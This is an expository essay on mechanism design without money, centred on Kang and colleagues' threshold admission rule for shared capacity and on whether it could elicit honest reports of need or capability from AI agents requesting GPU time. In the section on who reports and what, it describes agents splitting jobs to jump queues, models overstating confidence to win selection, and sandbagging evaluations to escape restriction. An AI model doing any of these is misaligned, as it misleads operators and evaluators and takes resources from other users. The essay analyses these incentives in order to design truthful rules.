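# Truthful Admission Without Payments, and Whether It Could Elicit Honest Reports of Need or Capability from AI Systems

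## Why honest reports are hard to obtain without payments

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making joint decisions when each participant knows something the rule-maker does not and may gain by misstating it. Its best-known rules use money to keep participants honest, but some settings cannot use payments. *Mechanism Design without Money via Stable Matching* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2011) lists elections, organ donation and school admissions as examples. Shared computing is another, because many public and in-house clusters do not charge for computing time.

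For example, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) let researchers and companies each request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. (A GPU hour is an hour on one graphics processor, the chip that most AI work runs on.) About 8 million hours were available in total, so six maximum requests would have exceeded the supply. Companies had to contribute some spending of their own, but university groups did not. Reviewers judged the science and did not score the section stating how many hours the applicant wanted. A university group that needed only 300,000 hours therefore had little reason not to request 600,000. This does not prove that anyone padded a request, but demand for free hours is large. A separate British offer to startups drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to Sovereign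 AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing partnership, also gives successful applicants their time free of charge.

The applicant can be an AI system. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied Harvard's research cluster in July 2026. People running coding agents (programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands in a loop) were 19.5% of the users, but they submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU hours. Every job on such a cluster needs a request stating its processors, memory and running time in advance, and sometimes an AI system writes that request. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Agent*, describe a service in which an AI assistant can draft the request, stating the minimum resources the task needs to run and the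 maximum it could put to use.

### The terms of the problem

Suppose a cluster has a capacity of 100 GPUs. Each applicant has a need, meaning the smallest amount of the resource with which it can do its task. One applicant might need 20 GPUs and another 45. The applicant knows its need but the operator does not, so the need is private information. Applicants report their needs, and a published rule, called a mechanism, determines the allocation from those reports. Each admitted applicant receives a slot, which is a place within the capacity that comes with a stated amount of the resource.

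A mechanism is strategy-proof, or truthful, if no participant can do better than report truthfully, whatever the others report. In symbols, let *U*(*q*, *t*, *others*) be the benefit to an applicant whose true need is *q* and who reports *t*. Strategy-proofness requires

*U*(*q*, *q*, *others*) ≥ *U*(*q*, *t*, *others*)

for every true need *q*, every false report *t* and every combination of reports from the rest. Kang, Jaramillo and Ying (2010), in *A Strategy-Proof and Non-monetary Admission Control Mechanism for Wireless Access Networks*, work with this condition for a public wireless network that may not charge its users. It is a demanding condition, but it has limits. It does not stop a group of applicants from coordinating their lies, and it cannot help an applicant that is wrong about its own need.

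### What a payment does

Suppose the operator could charge, and had one week on the cluster to sell to one of three companies. The week is worth £10,000 to Ash, £7,000 to Birch and £4,000 to Cedar. In a second-price auction, each company submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

If all three bid what the week is worth to them, Ash wins, pays £7,000 and comes out £3,000 ahead. Any other bid above £7,000 would win at the same price, and a bid below £7,000 would lose the week and the £3,000 gain. Birch could win only by bidding more than £10,000, and would then pay £10,000 for something worth £7,000. Cedar would lose £6,000 the same way. Nobody gains by lying, because a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan proves this for any number of bidders.

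Nisan also considers giving the item free to whoever reports the highest value. In that case, every bidder gains by exaggerating. Cedar could have claimed £50,000 in the auction too, but winning would have cost it more than the week was worth. The payment's only purpose is to make a high report unattractive to bidders for whom it would be false. This works because all three companies want money and can weigh it against the week.

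### Why identical slots reveal nothing

Without payments, choosing a better rule is not enough to remove the difficulty. Suppose there are *m* identical slots and *n* > *m* applicants, each of whom wants only one slot. Holding everyone else's reports fixed, let *p*(*r*) be one applicant's chance of getting a slot when it reports *r*, and let *u*(*a*) be the value of a slot to that applicant when the truth is *a*. We need to know only that *u*(*a*) is greater than zero.

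Now compare any two possible truths, *a* and *b*. If the truth is *a*, honesty must do at least as well as reporting *b*:

*u*(*a*) × *p*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*a*) × *p*(*b*).

The value *u*(*a*) cancels from both sides, leaving *p*(*a*) ≥ *p*(*b*). If the truth is *b*, the same reasoning gives *p*(*b*) ≥ *p*(*a*). Hence *p*(*a*) = *p*(*b*), and the applicant has the same chance whatever it reports. If the chances differed, everyone would send the report with the best chance.

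Honest reports are hard to obtain without payments mainly because the value an applicant places on a slot cancels out when the applicant compares possible reports. A slot may be worth a thousand times more to one applicant than to another, but both prefer a higher chance of getting one. Neither can show the difference by giving something up.

An operator can still favour some applicants on public grounds, such as being a university. But if it treats all applicants alike and always fills every slot, it can only run a plain lottery. When everyone sends the same report, each applicant has a chance of *m*/*n*. If one applicant changes its report, its own chance cannot change, and the others split the remainder equally, so they also keep a chance of *m*/*n* each. If a second applicant then changes its report, its chance cannot change either. The order of the two changes makes no difference, so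 the first applicant's chance is still *m*/*n*, and the rest again split the remainder equally. Repeating this step for the other applicants shows that every possible set of reports leads to the same lottery.

Requiring less than full strategy-proofness does not help here. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, require only that honesty be best on average over what the other applicants might report. If no reports are checked, an applicant's chance of receiving the resource must still be the same whatever they report. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, reach a similar conclusion for one-off allocation, where reports can show at most whether an applicant wants the resource at all.

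A more famous impossibility result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, covers joint choices among three or more outcomes when participants may rank those outcomes in any order. Under those conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are those that let a single participant dictate the result. Researchers usually get around this by studying problems where preferences follow a known pattern, and Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, cover several where truthful rules exist. Suppose three users of a cluster must agree on an hour for nightly maintenance, and each likes an hour less the further it is from their favourite. Taking the median of their stated favourites is strategy-proof, as Fotakis explains in lecture slides also titled *Mechanism Design without Money*. If the favourites are 1, 3 and 6 o'clock, the median is 3. The user who wants 6 changes nothing by saying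 9, and can move the result only by naming an hour earlier than 3, which makes it worse for that user. Preferences over identical slots also follow a known pattern, but it is the least helpful one possible, because every applicant ranks its own outcomes in the same order.

### What can break the deadlock

The proof relied on that shared ranking, a single round, and an operator who cannot catch a lie. Relaxing any of these assumptions can help.

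Suppose the cluster has one slot this week and one next month. Two developers both value this week's slot at 10, but one has a deadline and values next month's at only 1, while the other values it at 8. The operator lets each choose between a 60% chance of this week's slot, with nothing otherwise, and next month's slot for certain. The gamble has an expected value of 6 to both, so the developer with the deadline takes it and the other waits. Their choices reveal which of them is less able to wait, without any payment. The drawback in this example is that the developer with the deadline has a 40% chance of getting nothing. *Who Cares More?* (2021) sets out the general problem of designing such a menu of lotteries for housing, medical appointments and school places, so that each type of applicant prefers the lottery meant for it. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025)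 examines a related problem with two objects, where chances of getting one or the other stand in for money, and shows that even the best such rule leaves some possible gains unrealised.

Needs can separate applicants in the same way. A slot of 20 GPUs is useful to an applicant that needs 20 and worthless to one that needs 45. Kang and colleagues' admission rule uses this difference.

When there are later rounds, the operator can make an applicant give up some future priority in exchange for priority today, for example by having it spend from a fixed budget of tokens. Blanchard and Jaillet show that over *T* rounds, the average loss compared with an operator who knew everyone's true values can shrink at least as fast as 1/√*T*. This result is of little help to an applicant or operator that expects only one round.

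Verification means any check that makes some false reports impossible or detectable. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2018), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, point out that it need not cover lies that would bring no benefit. When a check exposes any lie and a caught liar gets nothing, Erlanson and Kleiner's condition is that a report's chance of a slot may exceed the lowest chance on offer by no more than the chance that the report is checked. If the least favoured report carries a 20% chance of a slot and the operator checks a high report half the time, the high report can carry up to 70%. A liar who sends the high report then gets a slot only 20% of the time, the same as by reporting honestly.

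Operators already combine checks with later rounds. The research funder UKRI withheld the full grant of hours for its Innovator awards on Britain's national AI computing resource until a project had proved its plans feasible, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours.

### Who reports, and what they report

The reports discussed so far have mostly been about need. Operators and regulators also want honest reports of capability, meaning what an AI system can do. Either kind of report may come from the system itself or from the developer behind it, which makes four cases.

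| Who reports | What | Example | Tempting lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Need | A coding agent fills in a job request | Usually a larger need |
| Developer | Need | A company applies for free GPU hours | Usually a larger need |
| AI system | Capability | An agent states how likely its answer is to be right, or a model takes a test before release | Higher to win work, lower to avoid restriction |
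| Developer | Capability | A company describes its model to a customer or a regulator | Higher to win work, lower to avoid restriction |

Applicants are tempted to overstate their need when the operator grants what they ask for. They may do this out of greed, but Xie and colleagues note that users also tend to ask for too much because they fear a job will fail after a long wait in the queue. If short jobs go first, applicants are instead tempted to understate their need. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent could cut a long computation into five-minute pieces, save its progress after each, and jump the queue every time.

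Whether an AI system gains by overstating or understating its capability depends on how the report will be used. When a coordinating program assigns work to the agents that state the highest confidence, agents have a reason to claim more confidence than they have. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found that language models did this when high reports won selection, with the answers and the evidence held fixed. When a strong result brings tighter limits, a model may instead gain by sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability in an evaluation. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model a designer who evaluates an AI system before deciding what it may do, without knowing its preferences or abilities. The system can conceal an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. A developer can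 also face both incentives, with reason to overstate a system's capability to customers and understate it to regulators.

Understating need can also carry a natural penalty that is missing when a system understates its capability in order to escape a restriction. An applicant that understates its need may end up with a slot too small to do its task, while the system that hides its capability may get exactly what it wanted. This is a good reason to expect different answers for need and capability.

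### External payments and assigned rewards

An external payment is money or another transfer of value from outside the allocation, such as Ash's £7,000. Research on AI systems also uses "transfers" and "rewards" to mean a score or training reward that the designer assigns. A developer that trains a model can add or subtract points at no monetary cost. Bergemann and colleagues treat such rewards as free and unlimited in size, unlike the payments an auctioneer can make. They find that when several AI agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, a designer with these rewards can bring about any outcome.

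Assigned rewards prevent the cancellation in the proof. Suppose one report gives a system a 90% chance of a slot but deducts 5 points from its reward, while another gives a 50% chance and deducts nothing. The system does better with the first report only if a slot is worth more than 12.5 points to it, because the extra 40% chance is then worth more than 5 points. Systems that value a slot differently now choose different reports, as bidders do in an auction.

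This works only if the system values the points and the designer knows how much. Zhou and colleagues build such a scoring rule and assume that the operator can measure the benefit of being selected in the same units as the score. If the operator misses some of that benefit, an agent just short of the cutoff can again gain by exaggerating.

The designer must also control the reporter's rewards. A laboratory that shares a cluster among agents it trains itself may have that control. The officials who gave out hours on Isambard-AI did not, because points have no value to an outside developer unless they can be exchanged for something. If points give priority in the next call for applications, the incentive comes from that later round, and an applicant that doesn't plan to return can ignore it.

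## Theory: an admission rule under which no one gains by misstating need

Kang and colleagues designed an admission rule for a wireless access point, the device that connects nearby phones and laptops to a network. The operator wants to admit as many users as possible, and a user's need is the lowest service rate it can work with. The rule uses differences in need to serve part of the purpose that a price would otherwise serve.

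### The model

Set the capacity to 1, so that every need is a fraction of the whole. On a cluster of 100 GPUs, a need of 0.30 means 30 GPUs. Let *q* be an applicant's need, *x* the amount it receives, and *u*(*q*, *x*) its benefit. The model assumes that

- if *x* < *q*, then *u*(*q*, *x*) = 0;
- if *x* ≥ *q*, then *u*(*q*, *x*) is never negative, and never falls as *x* rises.

A slot smaller than the need therefore has no partial value. The model doesn't specify how much an applicant benefits from a slot larger than the need. Some applicants may have no use for anything extra, while others may use everything they can get. The operator doesn't know which kind an applicant is, so Kang and colleagues count a rule as truthful only if honesty is best for every benefit function that fits the two conditions.

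They also require that the slots fit within the capacity and that every admitted applicant receive at least what it requested. The operator aims to admit as many applicants as possible, regardless of how much each would gain from a slot.

The operator cannot see size here, unlike in most work on packing a limited space. In *Packing a Knapsack with Items Owned by Strategic Agents* (2024), for example, participants also pay nothing and may hide some of their items, but they cannot lie about an item's size.

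### Why two obvious rules fail

For example, five applicants might need 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50. Together they need 1.30, so not all of them fit. The four smallest needs add up to 0.80, so an operator who knew their true needs could admit those four.

If the rule is to admit the smallest requests first and give each applicant what it asked for, an applicant with any use for extra can gain by overstating its need. Suppose the applicant that needs 0.10 asks for 0.30. The four smallest requests are now 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to exactly 1, so the applicant is still admitted and gets three times what it needs.

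This rule fails only because some applicants can use more than they need. If none could, an applicant that overstated its need would gain nothing and risk exclusion, and one that understated it would get a slot too small to use.

Another idea is to adapt an auction so that it charges in capacity instead of money. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the standard generalisation of the second-price auction, charges each winner for the harm its presence does to the other bidders. In the conference version of their paper, Kang and colleagues tried charging for that harm in lost data, so that a winner that harms nobody gets a perfect connection. Suppose three users need 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 of the network, and the operator admits the two that need 0.4. Neither keeps the third user out, because it would not fit beside even one of them. Both therefore owe nothing and should each receive the entire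 network, which is impossible.

That would take a capacity of 2. An auctioneer who uses money can choose the winners and then set the prices freely, but a discount given as capacity comes out of the same pool that the winners share.

### The simple rule

Kang and colleagues start from a rule in which every winner gets the same amount:

1. Sort the requests from smallest to largest, and add an imaginary request of 1 at the end.
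2. Find the largest number *m* for which *m* times the (*m* + 1)th request is at most 1.
3. Admit the *m* smallest requests, and give each of those applicants an amount equal to the (*m* + 1)th request.

The smallest losing request therefore determines the size of a slot, much as the highest losing bid determines the price in a second-price auction.

In the example, *m* is 3, because three winners could each receive the amount of the fourth request (3 × 0.30 = 0.90), but four could not each receive the amount of the fifth (4 × 0.50 = 2). The applicants that need 0.10, 0.18 and 0.22 each get 0.30, and the other two get nothing. The rule admits three applicants although four would fit.

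Suppose the applicant that needs 0.22 tries to do better by misstating its need. Any request below 0.30 gets it the same slot of 0.30. If it asks for 0.35, the sorted requests become 0.10, 0.18, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50. Three slots of 0.35 would take 1.05, which is too much, so the rule admits only the two smallest requests and the applicant loses its place.

The applicant that needs 0.30 can get in by asking for less. If it asks for 0.20, the sorted requests are 0.10, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.50. The rule admits the three smallest and gives each of them 0.22. That is too little for the applicant that lied, so it is no better off than if it had told the truth, but it has pushed out the honest applicant that needs 0.22.

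The applicant that needs 0.50 is in the same position. It can be admitted only if it requests less than 0.22, and it would then receive 0.22.

### What every truthful rule looks like

In each of these cases, the lie could change whether the applicant got in but could not improve the slot. Kang and colleagues prove that this is true of every truthful rule of this kind that is deterministic, meaning that it uses no randomness. They call this the highest-winning-bid theorem.

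Fix the requests of everyone except one applicant. The theorem's condition is that those other requests determine a threshold, *z*, such that

- if the applicant requests *z* or less, it gets in and receives exactly *z*;
- if it requests more than *z*, it gets nothing.

A deterministic rule is truthful if and only if such a threshold exists for every applicant and every set of requests from the others. The applicant then cannot influence either the threshold or the amount received.

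Under a threshold *z*, an applicant cannot gain by misstating its need. If it needs *z* or less, an honest request wins a slot of size *z*, which is large enough. Any other request of *z* or less wins the same slot, and a request above *z* wins nothing. If it needs more than *z*, an honest request wins nothing, as does any other request above *z*, and a request of *z* or less wins a slot too small to use.

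To prove the converse, suppose that a deterministic rule is truthful, and consider all the requests with which our applicant would win, given the others' requests.

All of these requests must receive the same amount, *z*. If a request of 0.15 received 0.20 and a request of 0.25 received 0.30, an applicant that needed 0.15 and valued the extra would ask for 0.25.

Every request up to *z* must win. If a request of 0.18 lost while *z* was 0.30, an applicant that needed 0.18 would send a winning request instead and receive 0.30, which is more than enough.

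No request above *z* can win, because the winner would receive less than it asked for, which the model forbids. The winning requests are therefore exactly those from 0 to *z*, which completes the proof.

The proof relies on two further assumptions, although Kang and colleagues present the theorem as needing none. The first is the condition just used, that no winner receives less than it requested. The second is that a request of zero always wins, which they defend on the grounds that admitting a user who asks for no service uses no resources. Without this second assumption, the theorem would be false as stated. An operator could ban one applicant outright, and that applicant would have no reason to lie, but none of its requests could win, so it would have no threshold. This is a technicality, because one could also describe the ban as a threshold below zero.

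The result depends more on the requirement that honesty be best for every permitted benefit function. The step showing that all winning requests receive the same amount relies on an applicant that values getting more than it needs. If the operator somehow knew that no applicant did, it could go back to giving each winner what it asked for.

Similar results hold beyond wireless networks. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) studies rules that match applicants to institutions such as schools. Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each applicant always receives their favourite option from a menu that depends only on the other applicants' reports. In the admission problem, the menu has two items, a slot of size *z* and no slot. *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (2014) uses the counterpart for auctions of a good in unlimited supply, where an auction is truthful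 if and only if each bidder's threshold price depends only on the other bids.

Under the simple rule, an applicant's threshold is the *j*th smallest request among the other applicants, where *j* is the largest number for which *j* times that request is at most 1. For the applicant that needs 0.22, the others request 0.10, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.50. Since 3 × 0.30 = 0.90 is below 1 and 4 × 0.50 = 2 is above it, *j* is 3 and the threshold is 0.30. For the applicant that needs 0.30, the others request 0.10, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.50, and the threshold is 0.22.

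### Why ties break the simple rule

One case is still missing. The calculation does not settle what happens when a request exactly equals the threshold.

If two applicants in the example need 0.30, so that the needs are 0.10, 0.18, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50, the simple rule still creates three slots of 0.30. Two go to the smallest requests, and the tied applicants toss a coin for the last. Either of them can lie and ask for 0.29, which ranks it third and guarantees it a slot. The slot is still 0.30 because its rival asked for that much, so the lie doubles its chance of getting exactly what it needs.

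Ties do no such harm in a second-price auction. If two bidders both value an item at £7,000, the winner pays £7,000 and is no better off than the loser, so neither cares who wins. In the admission problem, a winner that receives exactly what it needs gets the full benefit of being able to do its task, while a loser gets none.

Kang and colleagues call the simple rule weakly truthful because honesty is best except when two requests are equal. If needs vary continuously, ties have probability zero. They still wanted a rule without the exception, and they proved a theorem about the form it must take.

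The theorem concerns rules that ignore applicants' identities and use chance, if at all, only to choose between equal requests. If such a rule is truthful and never gives a winner less than it asked for, it must admit either all applicants that make the same request or none of them.

The proof begins with the fact that, under a truthful rule, a lower request never has a worse chance of admission than a higher one. If it did, an applicant would ask for more than it needed, since the larger slot would still cover its need. Now suppose that two applicants both request 0.30 and that one of them has a chance of admission strictly between zero and one. If that applicant requested 0.29 instead, it would be tied with nobody, so the rule must admit it either always or never. Its chance is at least as good as it was at 0.30, so the rule must always admit it.

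A truthful rule cannot leave tied applicants with an uncertain chance of a place, because an applicant could then gain by lying. If a request of 0.29 always brings a slot of at least 0.30, an applicant that needs 0.30 gains by asking for 0.29, which guarantees it a place. If the slot is sometimes smaller, say 0.292, an applicant that needs 0.29 can ask for 0.298 instead. By the same reasoning as before, it will still certainly get in, and it will now receive at least 0.298, so it gains if it values the extra.

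A rule covered by the theorem can leave all of the capacity unused. Suppose that ten applicants each need 0.20. Five of them would fit, but the rule has to treat all ten alike, and because it cannot admit them all, it admits nobody.

The theorem does not cover rules that leave the outcome to chance even between applicants whose requests differ. For example, an operator could announce five slots of 0.20 before seeing any requests, then draw lots among all applicants that ask for 0.20 or less. Nobody gains by lying, because every qualifying request has the same chance of the same slot. However, the operator has to guess a good slot size without learning anything from the requests.

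### The adjusted rule

Kang and colleagues instead keep the simple rule and lower some of its thresholds slightly, so that either all tied applicants qualify or none do.

Let *s* be an applicant's threshold under the simple rule, which is the *j*th smallest of the other requests. The operator chooses a parameter *d* between 0 and 1 in advance. The adjusted threshold, *z*, is

- *z* = *s*, if *s* ≤ 1/(*j* + 1);
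- *z* = (1 − *d*) × *s* + *d* × 1/(*j* + 1), if *s* > 1/(*j* + 1).

Comparing *s* with 1/(*j* + 1) tests whether there is room for one more applicant. If *s* is no larger than 1/(*j* + 1), then *j* + 1 applicants could each receive *s*. An applicant whose request ties with *s* can therefore be admitted alongside its rival, and the threshold can stay where it is. If *s* is larger, *j* + 1 slots of that size will not fit, so the rule lowers the threshold part of the way towards 1/(*j* + 1), and *d* determines how far.

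Return to the original needs of 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50, with *d* = 0.1. For each of the three winners, *j* is 3 and *s* is 0.30. That is more than 1/4, so the threshold becomes

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.295.

For the two losers, *j* is also 3 but *s* is only 0.22. That is less than 1/4, so nothing changes.

| Need | Threshold under the simple rule | Threshold under the adjusted rule | Amount received under the adjusted rule |
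|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | None |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 | None |

The same three applicants get in, and each gives up 0.005 compared with the simple rule.

The adjustment has a larger effect in the version with two applicants that need 0.30. Both now face a threshold of 0.295, so both are rejected. Neither would gain by asking for less, because a slot of 0.295 would be too small. Reporting truthfully is again best, but the adjusted rule admits only two applicants, while the simple rule admitted three.

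Each threshold still depends only on the other requests, so the adjusted rule is truthful by the highest-winning-bid theorem, even when there are ties. The slots also fit. Kang and colleagues first prove that all winners still receive the same amount. If a winner's threshold stayed at *s*, there are at most *j* + 1 winners, each receiving no more than 1/(*j* + 1). If it moved down, every winner asked for less than *s*, so there are at most *j* winners, and *j* slots of size *s* fit by the definition of *j*. The total is at most 1 in both cases.

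This rule comes from a revision that Kang and colleagues posted in July 2011. In the conference version, the adjustment depended on the smallest of the other applicants' needs, so winners could receive slightly different amounts. With a parameter of 0.1, the applicant that needs 0.10 would have received 0.282, and the other two winners would have received 0.29 each.

### How many applicants get in

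The simple rule always admits at least half as many applicants as any rule could, rounding down. If seven would fit, it admits at least three.

To see why, suppose the rule admits *m* applicants. It stopped at *m* because *m* + 1 slots would not have fitted, which means *m* + 1 times the (*m* + 2)th request is more than 1. Any group of 2*m* + 2 applicants includes at least *m* + 1 whose requests are at least as large as the (*m* + 2)th, and those requests alone exceed the capacity. So no rule that gives winners what they ask for can admit more than 2*m* + 1.

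Kang and colleagues also compare the rule with an operator who knows every need but must give all winners equal slots. The rule admits at most one applicant fewer than that operator would. In the five-applicant example, the two admit the same number, because four equal slots would have to be 0.30 each, for a total of 1.20, which exceeds the capacity. The fourth applicant therefore loses its place because the slots must be equal.

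The guarantee covers the number of applicants admitted, not the share of capacity used, which can be very low. If the needs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30, all seven would fit, with 0.03 to spare. But four slots of 0.28 would exceed the capacity, so the rule admits only three applicants, gives each of them 0.04, and leaves 88% of the capacity idle. The rule also turns away at least one applicant whenever there are two or more, however little they need, because *n* slots of size 1 never fit, so it makes little sense when the cluster is half empty.

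A similar mechanism that uses payments suggests a fix. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) studies a buyer with a fixed budget, *B*, and sellers who each privately know their own cost. When all sellers are equally useful, its rule finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th-lowest cost is at most *B*/*k*. The buyer hires the *k* cheapest sellers and pays each the smaller of *B*/*k* and the next-lowest cost.

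Replacing budget with capacity, cost with need and payment with slot turns this into an admission rule. With the seven needs above, the fourth request is below 1/4 and the fifth is above 1/5, so *k* is 4. Four applicants get in and each receives 0.25, which uses the whole capacity. An applicant's own request still affects only whether it gets in, so honesty is still best when there are no ties. The translated rule always admits as many applicants as the all-knowing operator with equal slots, and can admit everyone when needs are small. In the original five-applicant example, it gives three slots of 0.30, as the simple rule does. Ties at the cut-off would still require a small reduction in the threshold, because an applicant that receives exactly its need gains a great deal, unlike a seller who gains nothing from receiving exactly its cost.

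The adjusted rule has no worst-case guarantee. With the ten applicants that each need 0.20, every threshold falls just below 0.20 and nobody is admitted. This can also happen without exact ties. Kang and colleagues consider needs of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.90 with *d* = 0.1. The simple rule admits the applicant with the smallest need. Under the adjusted rule, that applicant's threshold is 0.77, so it is rejected, as are the other two, whose needs also exceed their thresholds. In rare cases the adjusted rule admits more applicants than the simple rule. With needs of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, it admits both tied applicants, while the simple rule admits only one.

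Such cases should be uncommon if the operator picks a small *d*, and Kang and colleagues put a limit on how common they can be. The probability that the two rules admit different applicants is at most

*d* × *n* × *K*.

Here *d* is the parameter that controls how far thresholds fall (the largest value, if the operator varies it with *j*), and *n* is the number of applicants. *K* is an upper bound on the joint probability density of the applicants' needs, which we treat as random. This density measures how tightly probability is concentrated around each combination of needs, so *K* describes how predictable the needs are. The limit applies only to who gets in, and the size of the slots may differ more often, as it did in the example.

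Suppose 20 applicants have needs that are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The density is then 1 throughout that range, so *K* is 1. With *d* = 0.001, the two rules admit different applicants at most 2% of the time. In the remaining cases they admit the same applicants, so the simple rule's guarantee of at least half the maximum also holds for the adjusted rule.

The limit weakens quickly when the operator knows more about the needs. If each of the 20 needs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the density doubles for each applicant, and *K* becomes 2²⁰, or about a million. To bring the limit back to 2%, *d* would have to be about one billionth. The rules may disagree much less often than the limit allows, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

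The limit does not apply if needs come in standard sizes, because their distribution then has no density. On a real cluster, applicants ask for whole GPUs, often in round numbers such as 8 or 16, and identical copies of one program would all have the same need. Ties are then common, and a smaller *d* does not make them rarer. Kang and colleagues left the case of discrete amounts for future work.

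## Theory: whether the rule's assumptions hold for AI systems and developers

Kang and colleagues had phones and laptops in mind, and their paper does not discuss AI. But anyone can derive from their theorems how the adjusted rule would handle requests from AI systems and developers.

The guarantee that no applicant gains by misstating its need rests on three assumptions: each applicant has no use for a slot below its need, knows what it needs, and files only one request. The guarantee also doesn't settle whether an applicant will tell the truth when lying would leave it equally well off.

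### A request of zero pays as well as the truth

Under the adjusted rule, a winner gets a slot equal to its threshold, whatever it asked for. This makes lying useless, but it also makes a request of zero as good as an honest one.

| Request | If the need is at or below the threshold | If the need is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | A usable slot | Nothing |
| Zero | The same usable slot | A slot too small to use |
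| More than the truth | The same slot, or nothing if the request exceeds the threshold | Nothing |

In the five-applicant example, where the needs are 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.50, the applicant that needs 0.22 gets 0.295 whether it asks for 0.22 or for zero. The applicant that needs 0.30 gets nothing if it is honest, and a slot of 0.22, which it cannot use, if it asks for zero. An applicant can lose its place by overstating its need but loses nothing by understating it, so one with any doubt about its position has a reason to lean towards asking for zero.

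A report is a dominant strategy if no other report ever does better for the participant, whatever the others do. Strategy-proofness makes the truth a dominant strategy, but Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out in *Secure implementation* that it may not be the only one, and that participants who choose another dominant strategy can spoil the outcome. They prove that a strategy-proof rule avoids this problem if and only if every change of report that can alter the outcome also alters the participant's own benefit in at least one situation.

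The second-price auction meets this condition. A bidder who values the item at £10,000 but bids £8,000 will lose it if a rival bids £9,000. The admission rule does not meet the condition, because an applicant that asks for zero can push others out but can never affect its own benefit. An AI system trained by trial and error on the results of its requests would earn the same reward for every request between zero and the threshold. It would learn not to ask for too much, but the reward would not train it to report truthfully.

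Dishonest requests from applicants with nothing to lose harm other applicants. Suppose the two applicants that need 0.30 and 0.50 both ask for zero. With the parameter *d* at 0.1, the adjusted rule creates four slots of 0.218. Two go to the applicants that need 0.10 and 0.18, and the other two go to the applicants that asked for zero, which cannot use them. The applicant that needs 0.22 faces a threshold of 0.18 and gets nothing. Two applicants can do their tasks, compared with three when everyone was honest.

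If all five applicants ask for zero, every threshold is zero. All five are admitted, but their slots have size zero and none of the capacity is used. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no applicant can gain by changing only its own request. Any positive request would exceed its threshold.

The variant adapted from budget-limited buying, which gives *k* winners up to 1/*k* each, does better here. If all five applicants ask for zero, each gets 0.20, which is enough for the two smallest needs. The operator still learns nothing from the requests, but it divides the capacity equally instead of wasting it.

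### What a small cost can repair

Suppose an applicant loses a small amount, *c*, when it holds a slot it cannot use. It might waste time loading a job that then crashes, or an operator that trains the agent might deduct points. An applicant whose need exceeds its threshold then gets 0 if it reports its true need and −*c* if it requests zero, so the truth is strictly better. An honest applicant that knows its need never loses *c*, because the rule never gives a winner less than it asked for.

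When an applicant's need is at or below its threshold, telling the truth and requesting zero still leave it equally well off. But the applicant cannot see its threshold in advance, and every understatement now does worse than the truth for some thresholds. Every overstatement does too, as long as a usable slot has some value. Telling the truth therefore becomes the only dominant strategy. The equilibrium in which everyone requests zero also disappears, because each applicant would rather be honest and get nothing than hold a useless slot.

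In theory, any cost above zero is enough. In practice, the applicant has to notice it and care about it.

An applicant that will be rejected anyway gives up nothing by overstating. If the applicant that needs 0.30 asks for 0.40, it gets nothing, as before. But three slots of 0.40 will not fit, so the rule now admits only the applicants that need 0.10 and 0.18, and the honest applicant that needs 0.22 loses its place. These reports also form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody holds a useless slot. A developer that wants to keep a rival from getting a slot could therefore overstate without hurting itself.

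Saijo and colleagues call a rule securely implementable if telling the truth is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. They show that a rule is not securely implementable if a participant can change the outcome without changing its own benefit, as the applicant that needs 0.30 can here.

Bad equilibria seem to affect how people play. Bochet (2023) describes an experiment by Cason and colleagues (2006) that compared two strategy-proof rules, only one of which had bad equilibria. Under that rule, participants got stuck in the bad equilibria and played their dominant strategy barely half the time. They played it far more often under the other rule. Neither was an admission rule, but the comparison suggests that proving a rule strategy-proof is a poor way to predict how many participants will tell the truth.

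### When a smaller slot is still worth something

The applicant that needs 0.30 tells the truth only because a slot of 0.22 is worthless to it. If a slot of 0.22 let it do part of its work, the applicant would gain by asking for 0.22.

That particular lie does little harm. The adjusted rule now gives slots of 0.22 to four applicants, including the one that really needs 0.22. The two with the smallest needs get less than the 0.295 they would have received without the lie, but still more than they need.

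However, the applicant had to know its threshold to choose that request. Without that knowledge, its best request is the smallest amount that is of any use to it. If that is 0.15, it still gets 0.22, but the applicant that needs 0.22 now faces a threshold of 0.18 and loses its place. If every amount has some value, requesting zero goes from being as good as the truth to being better whenever the truth would lose and the threshold is above zero, so everyone has a reason to request zero.

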